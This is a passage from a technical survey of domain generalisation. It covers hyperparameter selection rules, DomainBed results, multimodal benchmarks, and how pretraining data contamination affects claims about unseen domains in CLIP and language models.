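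Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice of settings as part of the method, and they call a method incomplete if it has no rule for making that choice. Choosing settings, like training, requires an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that some earlier researchers never described how they chose their settings, and so may have used test data. They compare three rules for choosing settings.

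| Rule | How it scores a candidate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | Accuracy on validation examples from all the sources, pooled | The target resembles the sources |
| Leave-one-domain-out selection | Average accuracy on each source after training on the others; the winner then trains on all the sources | Sources and target come from one distribution over domains |
| Oracle selection | Accuracy on validation examples from the target | Labelled target data are available, which the goal forbids |

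Leave-one-domain-out selection uses only the source domains. If sketches are the target on PACS, each candidate trains on only two of the three source styles (art, cartoons and photographs) and is scored on the third, with each style held out in turn.

Oracle selection gives a rough idea of how well a method could do with well-chosen settings, but it is not a legitimate way to build a model for an unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to 20 evaluations on the target domain per method, one for each setting, at the end of training. With unlimited access, one could train on the target.

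Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule that uses only source data can always pick the most accurate model. The argument resembles the one about reversed labels. If two candidate models disagree about an input, the first is right on one possible target and the second on another, but the source data are the same in both cases. A useful rule therefore needs an assumption about which targets will occur.

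### What the main families of methods assume

Feature-matching methods train a representation that has the same distribution in every source domain. They assume that the match will extend to the target domain and that similar features will have the same labels there. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features, while MMD uses a more general distance between distributions. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail.

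Invariant prediction methods such as IRM assume that a relation that is stable across the source domains also holds in the target domain, while group DRO assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources.

Other methods simulate a domain shift during training. MLDG repeatedly treats some of the source domains as if they were the target and favours updates on the remaining sources that also lower the loss on these simulated targets. This helps if the real target differs from the sources in roughly the way the sources differ from one another.

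Data augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring photographs, relies on the alterations resembling the changes in the target domain. Mixup blends pairs of examples from different domains, together with their labels.

### DomainBed

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed to compare such methods under identical conditions. The first release had seven image data sets and nine algorithms, including ERM. For each algorithm and target domain, they tried 20 random settings and applied all three selection rules. They repeated the study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

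The table gives the average accuracy on unseen domains across the seven data sets, in percent. C-DANN is a version of DANN that matches features separately for each class.

| Algorithm | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
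| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

ERM never ranks first, but no method beats it by a full point under any rule. Results depend more on the choice of rule than on the choice among the better methods.

ERM also beat the best published results on the four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, by 0.8 points on Rotated MNIST, a little over 1 on PACS, 1.5 on VLCS (photographs from four older collections) and 2.0 on OfficeHome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain most of this. If so, some of the gains that earlier researchers reported may have come from comparing a new method with a weak version of ERM. They do not claim to have refuted those researchers, since the other methods might benefit from the same techniques.

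### How a selection rule fails on Coloured MNIST

Coloured MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in two domains and misleads in another, shows what happens when a rule's assumption is false.

| Algorithm | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

Each score is an average over three rounds, each with a different domain as the target. The original construction's reversal rates of 10%, 20% and 90% roughly explain ERM's scores.

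With source validation, a network tested on the 10% or 20% domain has the 90% domain among its sources. Colour then predicts almost nothing across the pooled sources, so the network relies on shape and gets about 75% on the target. When the target is the 90% domain, colour is a better clue than shape in both sources, so the network relies on colour and gets about 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53, close to the reported 52.0.

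Leave-one-domain-out selection does much worse because holding out one of two sources leaves a single source for training, and in any single source colour predicts the label better than shape does. Suppose the target is the 10% domain. A network trained on the 20% domain learns the colour rule and scores 10% on the 90% domain, while a network trained on the 90% domain learns the reverse rule and scores 20% on the 20% domain. A network that had learned nothing would score 50% on both, so this selection method favours settings under which the network learns as little as possible. The same happens when the target is the 20% domain. When the target is the 90% domain, the colour rule does well on both sources, so networks that learn it are selected. Target scores of 50%, 50% and 10% would average 37%, and the reported figure is 34.2%.

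A different problem arises with IRM, whose score depends on how its settings are chosen. With oracle selection, IRM reached 70.2%, near what the shape rule can achieve, but with source validation it did no better than ERM. On the sources at 10% and 20%, a network that uses colour scores about ten points higher than one that has learned to ignore it. Source validation therefore favours settings under which IRM's penalty has failed to make the network ignore colour.

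This one data set strongly affects DomainBed's averages. Without it, ERM averages 69.5% under source validation and 68.7% under leave-one-domain-out selection. The gap between the two selection rules therefore falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. MMD's lead over ERM also disappears under both leave-one-domain-out and oracle selection.

### Attempts at a better selection rule

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether a more careful use of leave-one-domain-out scores could improve on source validation. He kept the training method fixed and varied only its settings, with 64 candidates for each target. He first designed a selection rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, using their target results. The rule keeps the 16 candidates with the best source validation scores, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out average minus the standard deviation across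 domains, which penalises uneven performance.

He then froze the rule and applied it to 14 new targets from two other data sets. It gained 0.10 points on average over source validation, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96, and did better on five targets and worse on nine. In all 14 cases, the rule's choice had a better leave-one-domain-out score than source validation's choice, so the rule worked as designed on the sources, but its advantage there did not carry over to the targets.

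One possible reason is that leave-one-domain-out scores come from networks trained on fewer domains than the final network. With three sources, each candidate trains on two, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. Zaveri's experiments cannot distinguish this from the more basic possibility that differences between the sources poorly predict how the target differs from them.

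On the eight targets he used for design, the setting that source validation chose was on average 0.9 points less accurate than the best of the 64. That is an upper estimate of what better selection could gain there, because the best of 64 noisy scores is partly lucky. (On TerraIncognita, repeating the training of one setting with a new random seed typically changed the target accuracy by a couple of points.)

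Liu and colleagues studied how to choose the checkpoint at which to stop training. Among checkpoints within half a point of the best accuracy on the source domains, they picked the one that gave the most reliable probabilities on those domains. Over 360 training runs on two data sets, this made the probabilities slightly more reliable on the target domain and raised accuracy there by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50.

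The limit on source accuracy was essential. Without it, the rule selected only for calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers, and picked the untrained network in about 95% of the runs on OfficeHome. That network is well calibrated because it has little confidence in any answer and is almost always wrong, with an accuracy of about 2% on the target.

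### Testing one model on several targets

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that oracle selection can still influence results when researchers follow DomainBed's rules. A researcher may use source validation for every reported number but have already narrowed the range of settings after seeing which ones worked on the target. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

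To measure the effect, they trained on three of the six domains in each of DomainNet and NICO++, tested on the other three, and compared oracle selection with source validation. They then restricted oracle selection to one setting for two or three targets at once. The table shows how many points oracle selection gained.

| Test domains | One target at a time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real images, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
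| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The gain could not have increased. If $a_t(h)$ is the accuracy on target $t$ with setting $h$, then

$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} a_t(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\max_h a_t(h)$$

because a single setting can at best equal the settings chosen separately for each target. The experiment is informative about the size of the effect. An advantage of up to 1.26 points is larger than any lead over ERM in DomainBed's averages, so a comparison between a method tuned on the target and a baseline tuned on the sources says very little.

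Yu and colleagues then compared ten algorithms under a revised procedure. They tested two domains at a time on the two larger data sets, and started from networks pretrained without category labels. The table shows average accuracy over five data sets for six of the algorithms. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network than ResNet-50.

| Algorithm | Old procedure, ResNet-50 | New procedure, ResNet-50 | New procedure, ViT |
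|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| SagNet | 70.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |

Fishr and SagNet, which both aim for some form of invariance, lost their lead over ERM under the new procedure. It isn't clear why, because the procedure changed both the pretraining and the number of targets. The changes in rank with the ViT mean little, since the algorithms in second to sixth place are within 0.2 points of one another.

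SWAD came first every time, two to three points ahead of ERM. It averages the network's weights over a stretch of training, which tends to make the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. It does not try to make features or predictions the same across domains. SWAD's lead is the study's clearest evidence that a method can beat ERM, and it suggests that a good general training technique may help more on unseen domains than a method designed around domains.

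### Gains reported in 2025 and 2026

Papers still regularly report that new methods outperform ERM. How much such a result means depends on the network, the selection rule and the version of ERM used for comparison.

ERM's accuracy on PACS with a pretrained ResNet-50 was 85.7% in DomainBed's first release, 85.3% in a run by Yu and colleagues, and 83.8% in a table published by Nguyen and colleagues in 2026. A new method that scored 86% would beat ERM by between 0.3 and 2.2 points, depending on which of these baselines was used. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) copies the baseline scores for its PACS comparison from other papers. This saves a lot of computation, but the old baselines may have been tuned differently from the new method.

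Selection rules still vary. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports using the oracle rule. *PEER pressure* (2025), which studies training on a single source, also tunes its settings on the test data, but it reports that its method still beats competitors when the settings are chosen using source data or artificially altered source data. Most studies on recognising human activities from sensors use source validation, according to *HAROOD* (2025).

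Nguyen and colleagues report one of the larger gains under source validation. Their method, MESSI, routes each image through six small "expert" networks and matches features only between domains that share an expert. Using a small vision transformer called DeiT-S, it averages 66.2% over four DomainBed data sets, 4.3 points above ERM with the same transformer (61.9%). ERM also has a lower reported average of 59.8%, but that is with a ResNet-50, so it is a less comparable baseline.

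Results on PACS divide the gain further.

| Training with DeiT-S | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2% |
| ERM with the expert networks added | 89.1% |
| Experts, matching features across all the sources | 87.1% |
| MESSI | 90.9% |

More than half of the improvement comes from the architecture alone. Matching features across all the sources made results worse, while selective matching, together with training terms that keep the experts balanced and distinct, added 1.8 points. These results favour MESSI over uniform feature matching, but they come from its own developers. MESSI also took about 12 times as long to train as ERM with a ResNet-50, and using the same amount of compute to search for better ERM settings might close part of the gap.

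Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues in which ERM++, a version of ERM with additional tuning, beat all the recent leading methods on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found a smaller advantage, with no alternative objective significantly better than ERM overall under source validation. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points, and it beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs across all the settings tested.

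### A benchmark with video, sound and vibration

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* extends the comparison to predictors that combine several kinds of input. It compares nine methods, including ERM, on six data sets, with 95 combinations of source and target domains and 7,402 trained networks. It tests each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, then selects among them using validation data from the source domains.

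The data sets cover three tasks. In EPIC-Kitchens and HAC, models recognise actions in video. The domains are different kitchens in EPIC-Kitchens, and humans, animals and cartoon figures in HAC. In HUST Motor, models diagnose faults in a motor from vibration and sound, under four operating conditions. In three other data sets, they judge whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. The table gives average accuracy for six of the methods, using video and sound for action recognition. The last row is for a model trained on the target domain itself, which shows how much room for improvement remains.

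| Method | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | HUST Motor | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 65.6 |
| SimMMDG | 63.4 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 64.7 |
| MOOSA | 63.8 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| CMRF | 63.6 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 66.5 |
| MBCD | 64.9 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 62.3 |
| GMP | 62.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 62.4 |
| Trained on the target | 71.1 | 92.8 | 99.9 | 75.2 |

The benchmark's designers conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM, and that none is consistently the best. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. MBCD leads on EPIC-Kitchens but falls below ERM on HUST Motor. But MOOSA and CMRF both beat ERM in every column, and also with the three other input combinations tried for action recognition. Over these ten comparisons, MOOSA's lead over ERM ranges from 1.0 to 8.3 points and averages 3.5.

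These wins call for some caution because picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results overstates its advantage, and several of the ten comparisons use the same videos, so they aren't independent. It would still be surprising for two methods to win all ten if the true differences were negligible.

The gains may have little to do with changes of domain, though. MOOSA adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, and CMRF prevents one kind of input from dominating the others. Both could also improve accuracy on familiar domains, so their held-out scores would help show whether they are especially useful on new ones.

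### Why most methods gain so little

Galstyan and colleagues investigate the possibility that the methods simply fail to do what their designers intended. They treat a network as a representation followed by a simple classifier, and measure four error rates. $e'_0$ is the error on the sources. $e'_1$ is the lowest error on the targets that any classifier could reach with the same representation. $e'_2$ is the error on the targets of the best classifier for sources and targets together, and $e'_3$ is the actual error on the targets. The actual error is then a sum of four parts:

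$$e'_3 = e'_0 + (e'_1 - e'_0) + (e'_2 - e'_1) + (e'_3 - e'_2)$$

Suppose the four error rates are 5%, 12%, 15% and 30%. The last part is 15 points, so half of the error comes from the choice of classifier, and a different classifier on the same representation would remove that half. If $e'_1$ were already 28%, the problem would be the representation, and no classifier built on it could help much.

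Galstyan and colleagues found different failures on different data sets. On Coloured MNIST, most methods made the representation invariant across the training domains, but not on the target domain. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, the invariance did extend to the new hospital, but the representation became less useful there. The Camelyon17 result is evidence against the assumption behind feature matching, because the methods matched the features and this still did not help. The researchers suggest keeping a rich representation and concentrating on the classifier, which considerably improved results in their experiments even with the most basic algorithms.

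Zhu and colleagues think ERM is so hard to beat because one classifier can be right in every domain of the usual image data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had made a similar observation about DomainBed, where Coloured MNIST is the only data set in which the domain clearly affects the right label for an image. They also doubted that these data sets reflect realistic problems, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

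This explains why methods designed to find a stable relation have little to correct on those benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why ERM still makes so many errors. Even if one classifier could work in every domain, training on a few domains may not produce it. On HAC, an action presumably has the same name whether a human or a cartoon figure performs it, yet the best method in the table scores 22 points below a model trained on the target domain. These benchmarks contain plenty of harmful shift, but perhaps not the kind that invariance penalties can fix.

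The remaining explanation is that some methods work but selection without target data hides their gains. This is clearly true of IRM on Coloured MNIST, where it gains 18 points under oracle selection. But on DomainBed's other six data sets, other methods don't pull ahead of ERM under oracle selection, as they would if the explanation held in general. Oracle selection raises ERM's average on those six from 69.5% to 70.7%, CORAL's from 69.8% to 71.0%, and IRM's from 68.4% to about 69%. CORAL has the highest average of all nine algorithms, and its lead over ERM is 0.3 points under both selection rules. However, oracle selection was limited to 20 random settings, so it would miss the gains of a method that works well only within a narrow range of settings.

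## What counts as unseen for a model pretrained on web data?

A domain can be missing from the source data even though the network has already trained on images from it. Researchers in this field usually pretrain an image network on a very large general collection of images, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on much smaller labelled data for the task, which here means the source domains. Leaving sketches out of fine-tuning does not make them unseen if the network learned from millions of sketches in pretraining.

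Overlap between pretraining data and test domains was a minor problem when networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images, nearly all photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimate in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that between 0.4% and 1.2% of its training images are renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The problem grew with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns to match images with captions from the web. One part of the model turns images into vectors, another does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of an image and its caption similar. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and it requires no fine-tuning.

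OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so researchers often study OpenCLIP, an open version trained on public collections such as LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M and found that at least 7.9% of the remaining 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions.

The rule against training on target examples should cover pretraining too, but researchers usually apply it only to fine-tuning. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization*, fine-tune a pretrained model that handles images and text, and report the best results so far on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. They define the target as a domain outside the labelled source domains. By that definition, clip art is unseen whenever the fine-tuning data exclude it, even if the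 model saw it in pretraining.

### Copies of the test images

Pretraining most obviously spoils a test when the pretraining data includes the test images. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION-400M for images from standard benchmarks by comparing CLIP image vectors. They found identical or near-identical copies of about 4.6% of the ImageNet test images they checked and 10.7% of those from OpenImages.

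OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images was 54.2% overall, 60.2% on the 271 images with an identical copy in LAION, and 67.7% on the 2,281 with a near-identical one. Accuracy on random subsets of the same sizes was 53.5% and 54.8%, so subset size doesn't explain the difference.

Near-identical copies appear to help more than identical ones, which is odd. This may be because the figure for identical copies is imprecise, with a standard error of about 3 points. Pictures with many near-identical copies on the web may also be easier, for example because they show a common product against a plain background. The random subsets do not control for this. A better control would be the accuracy, on the same pictures, of a model that had never trained on the copies.

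Whatever the cause, the effect on the overall score is small. Without the near-identical images, accuracy falls from 54.2% to 53.5%.

### Retraining CLIP without renditions

A model can also learn from a test domain without training on a copy of a test image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this domain contamination. If the test is a sketch of a violin, pretraining may have included thousands of other sketches, some of them of violins. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers removed the web images most similar to several test sets and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images were renditions, such as sketches, so the study had removed copies of test images while leaving other images from the same domain.

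To remove the domain, the researchers sorted the web images by style. They labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mostly according to whether the picture kept fine texture or simplified it. They then trained classifiers on these labels and kept only the images classified with high confidence, which left 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions.

They applied the same classifiers to the test sets and found that these were mixed too. In several of them, including DomainNet's photographs, paintings and clip art, at least 5% of the images belonged to the other domain. They removed these images and trained CLIP models from scratch on different collections of 57 million images. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

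| Training images | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On the cleaned test sets, a model pretrained only on photographs is less than half as accurate on renditions as one pretrained on random web images, although it is slightly more accurate on photographs. The gap on renditions was smaller on the original test sets, where the photograph-only model scored 22.0% and the model trained on random web images scored 40.7%. Cleaning the test sets widened the gap from 18.7 to 21.8 points.

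These figures also separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. The photograph-only model errs 21.9 points more often on renditions than on photographs. On the same renditions, it errs 21.8 points more often than the model trained on random web images. Nearly all of its extra error on renditions therefore seems to come from not having trained on them. (The two groups of test sets differ in their categories, so the match is less exact than it looks.)

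CLIP may still learn something general from photographs. Guessing would score below 1%, far less than 17.8%, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But 17.8% may overstate how well a model would do with no exposure to renditions. In a separate sample of web images, about 5% of those the classifier accepted as natural were something else. At that rate, almost 3 million of the 57 million would be something else, and some of those were presumably renditions.

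Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because the ratio of the two models' accuracies on renditions barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. This is reasonable evidence for somewhat larger collections but weaker evidence for models trained on billions of images, and the experiment covers only one pair of domains.

### Splitting the target by what the pretrained model already knows

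Retraining is expensive, so Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, kept the pretrained model and divided the test data instead. For each image in five DomainBed data sets, they computed an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between OpenCLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the correct label:

$$\text{alignment}(x,y) = \frac{\langle f_I(x),\, f_T(y)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(y)\rVert}$$

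Here $f_I$ is the image part of the model and $f_T$ the text part, both before fine-tuning. Images that scored below 0.15 were discarded because their labels were often wrong, and those above 0.4 because they often contained the name of the object in writing. The rest were divided at a score of 0.21. The model was then fine-tuned on the source domains with various methods and tested separately on the two parts of each target.

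| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% | 72.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned network close to the pretrained one, beats ERM by 12.6 points over all target images, a much larger lead than those in DomainBed's original comparison. But ERM is a poor baseline here, because fine-tuning with it made the pretrained model 6 points worse. Almost half of CLIPood's lead comes from avoiding that drop.

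Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining already provides and learn few new features from the source domains. CLIPood's accuracy is indeed 27.6 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones, but the model trained on the target domain also drops by 15.2 points, so more than half of the difference may arise because those images are harder. The remainder varies a lot between data sets, judging by accuracy on the poorly aligned images.

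| | DomainNet | OfficeHome | PACS | TerraIncognita | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPood | 33.9% | 63.9% | 87.2% | 19.9% | 80.7% |
| Trained on the target too | 48.8% | 61.9% | 92.9% | 83.2% | 92.4% |

CLIPood is 63 points behind on TerraIncognita, the wildlife photographs, but slightly ahead on OfficeHome. Excluding TerraIncognita reduces its average shortfall on poorly aligned images from 18.7 points to 7.6. The conclusion is convincing for TerraIncognita and fairly convincing for DomainNet, but it exaggerates the problem for the other three datasets.

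Teterwak and colleagues named the two parts "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". These names are misleading because the score measures how well the model matches an image with its label, and the researchers make no assumption about why the match is good or bad. A photograph of a street with a small car in it may align badly with "car" even if LAION contains hundreds of similar photographs. They found that larger objects tend to have higher scores, except in TerraIncognita. They also found that a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. So having similar pictures in the pretraining data is not enough for a good result.

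### Making a model forget

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) question whether the usual benchmarks contain distinct domains. They used a network that estimates how unfamiliar an input is, and found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together. They take this clustering, along with CLIP's high zero-shot accuracy, as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy for large pretrained models.

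In a harder test, CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet and evaluated on 33 other data sets. Accuracy was lower on data sets whose images and category names, taken together, differed more from ImageNet's, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 for the names alone and only −0.10 for the images alone. The harder data sets therefore seem to be mainly those with unfamiliar categories, and recognising these is a different problem from recognising familiar categories in a new style.

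They also tried to imitate a CLIP model that had never trained on DomainNet's domains, using a method called unlearning. A small classifier learns to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while CLIP's image encoder trains to make the two indistinguishable. The model also continues ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images so that it keeps its general abilities. The table includes a control that had only this ordinary training.

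| Zero-shot accuracy on | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| 33 other data sets, average | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

The unlearned model still correctly classifies nearly half of DomainNet's sketches. It is almost as accurate as the control on ImageNet-Sketch, a separate collection of sketches, so unlearning did not remove sketches as a domain. Unlearning also reduced accuracy on photographs and on data sets that it was not supposed to affect. Retraining without renditions was much more selective, halving accuracy on renditions and leaving accuracy on photographs intact.

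Unlearning can still be used to test how fine-tuning methods behave when they start from a model with some of its knowledge removed. Son and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions. Two methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state scored 33.2% and 43.0%, compared with 52.7% for the unlearned model without fine-tuning. This suggests that staying close to a pretrained model does not reliably preserve its accuracy on renditions. But they saw similar trends when they started from the original CLIP, so unlearning may not be the cause of the drop.

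The paper's own method, CLIP-DCA, scored 62.2%. It trains on 4,096 additional generated images in 512 styles. The image generator also learned from large image collections, so its images may have reintroduced some of the styles that the unlearning was meant to remove. A test of truly unseen styles would have to rule this out.

### Language models

The problem is harder to study in language models because most developers do not disclose their training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for semantic duplicates, which are training texts that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function that does this with different code.

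A search of all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The filters developers use to remove test questions missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of those for CodeForces.

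Then they tested how such duplicates affect scores. They split the 250 problems in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, into halves. For each problem in one half, they wrote four semantic duplicates and mixed these 500 texts into the fine-tuning data, making up 5% of the total. On the other half, which had no duplicates, accuracy was 9.9 to 11.4 points higher across three models than after fine-tuning on clean data.

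This is much like domain contamination in images. The untouched half of the benchmark contains new questions, but their domain has become a source domain, so the score on that half is a held-out score.

The size of the effect is less certain. For Olmo 3, the effect appeared only late in training, partly because the model trained on clean data got worse. Spiesberger and colleagues call the rate of duplicates realistic, but they estimated it from MBPP and found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. They also report that the gains mostly fail to carry over to related benchmarks. But the benchmark related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance, so its flat score is weak evidence that the gains don't carry over. For MBPP, duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned something useful.

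Controlled pretraining is possible for language too. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, which should contain no computer programs. They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text. They compared pairs of such models on HumanEval, giving each model some Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem.

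The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model had a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forwards, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

That is a small success, but it is easier to interpret than a high score from a model trained on the web. It is not quite domain generalisation, since the Python examples in the prompt are data from the target domain. Some later text also got past the date filter, so talkie knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call such models "contamination-free by construction". Text quality also affects the comparison with the twin, because errors in scanned books make learning less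 efficient.

### Does pretraining count?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that a test of domain generalisation has to control the model's pretraining data. They say web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. Their experiment supports this for renditions, because the same kind of model gets very different results when only the training data change. However, such tests are limited to domains that someone can filter out and to models that researchers can afford to train. A model that recognises 40% of photographs is much less accurate than the ones people use.

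The opposing view is that broad pretraining is a good way to reach the goal. A hospital wants few errors on its scans and has no reason to mind if the model trained on similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss this as a fundamental objection to their own work, since developers may aim to include all common tasks in the training distribution, so that generalising beyond it matters less. They call the objection valid, but reply that developers should then say openly that they have dropped the usual separation of training and test data. They add that interpolating between known examples may not be equivalent in practice to handling new ones.

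The user's argument is right about any domain that pretraining covers. But users need to know how often pretraining will cover their own domains, which a benchmark score does not measure. In the CLIP results, accuracy on renditions was 39.6% when pretraining included them and 17.8% when it did not. If the same accuracies hold for a user's domains, the user can expect 37.4% when pretraining covers nine in ten of them and 28.7% when it covers half, although the benchmark score would be 39.6% in both cases.

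Public benchmarks probably overstate how much pretraining data covers, because their images often come from the same web that supplies that data, while hospital scans and factory sensor readings are mostly private. Results from Teterwak and colleagues are consistent with this. On OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects, CLIPood slightly outperforms the model trained on the target domain, but on wildlife camera images it scores 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for the model trained on the target.

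A third option is to state each claim relative to the training data that someone has actually checked. "Unseen" can then mean several things.

| Claim | What someone has to check |
|---|---|
| The domain is new to fine-tuning | The list of source domains |
| The test examples are new to the model | Whether the pretraining data contain copies or close equivalents |
| The domain is new to the model | Whether the pretraining data contain any examples from that domain |

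Under the strict definition of domain generalisation, a test domain is unseen only if the training data contained no examples from it. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models. They can write new test questions after a model's training ends, which ensures that the model did not train on copies of them, but it may still have trained on other examples from the same domain. For instance, a model tested on a newly drawn sketch may have seen many other sketches in training.

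When a model's pretraining data is undisclosed, high scores are harder to interpret than low ones. Exposure to a domain during pretraining usually raises a score, so a high score may reflect either generalisation or familiarity. The planning model's complete failure in new domains is easier to interpret, because it would only be more striking if Qwen-3's pretraining data had included those domains.
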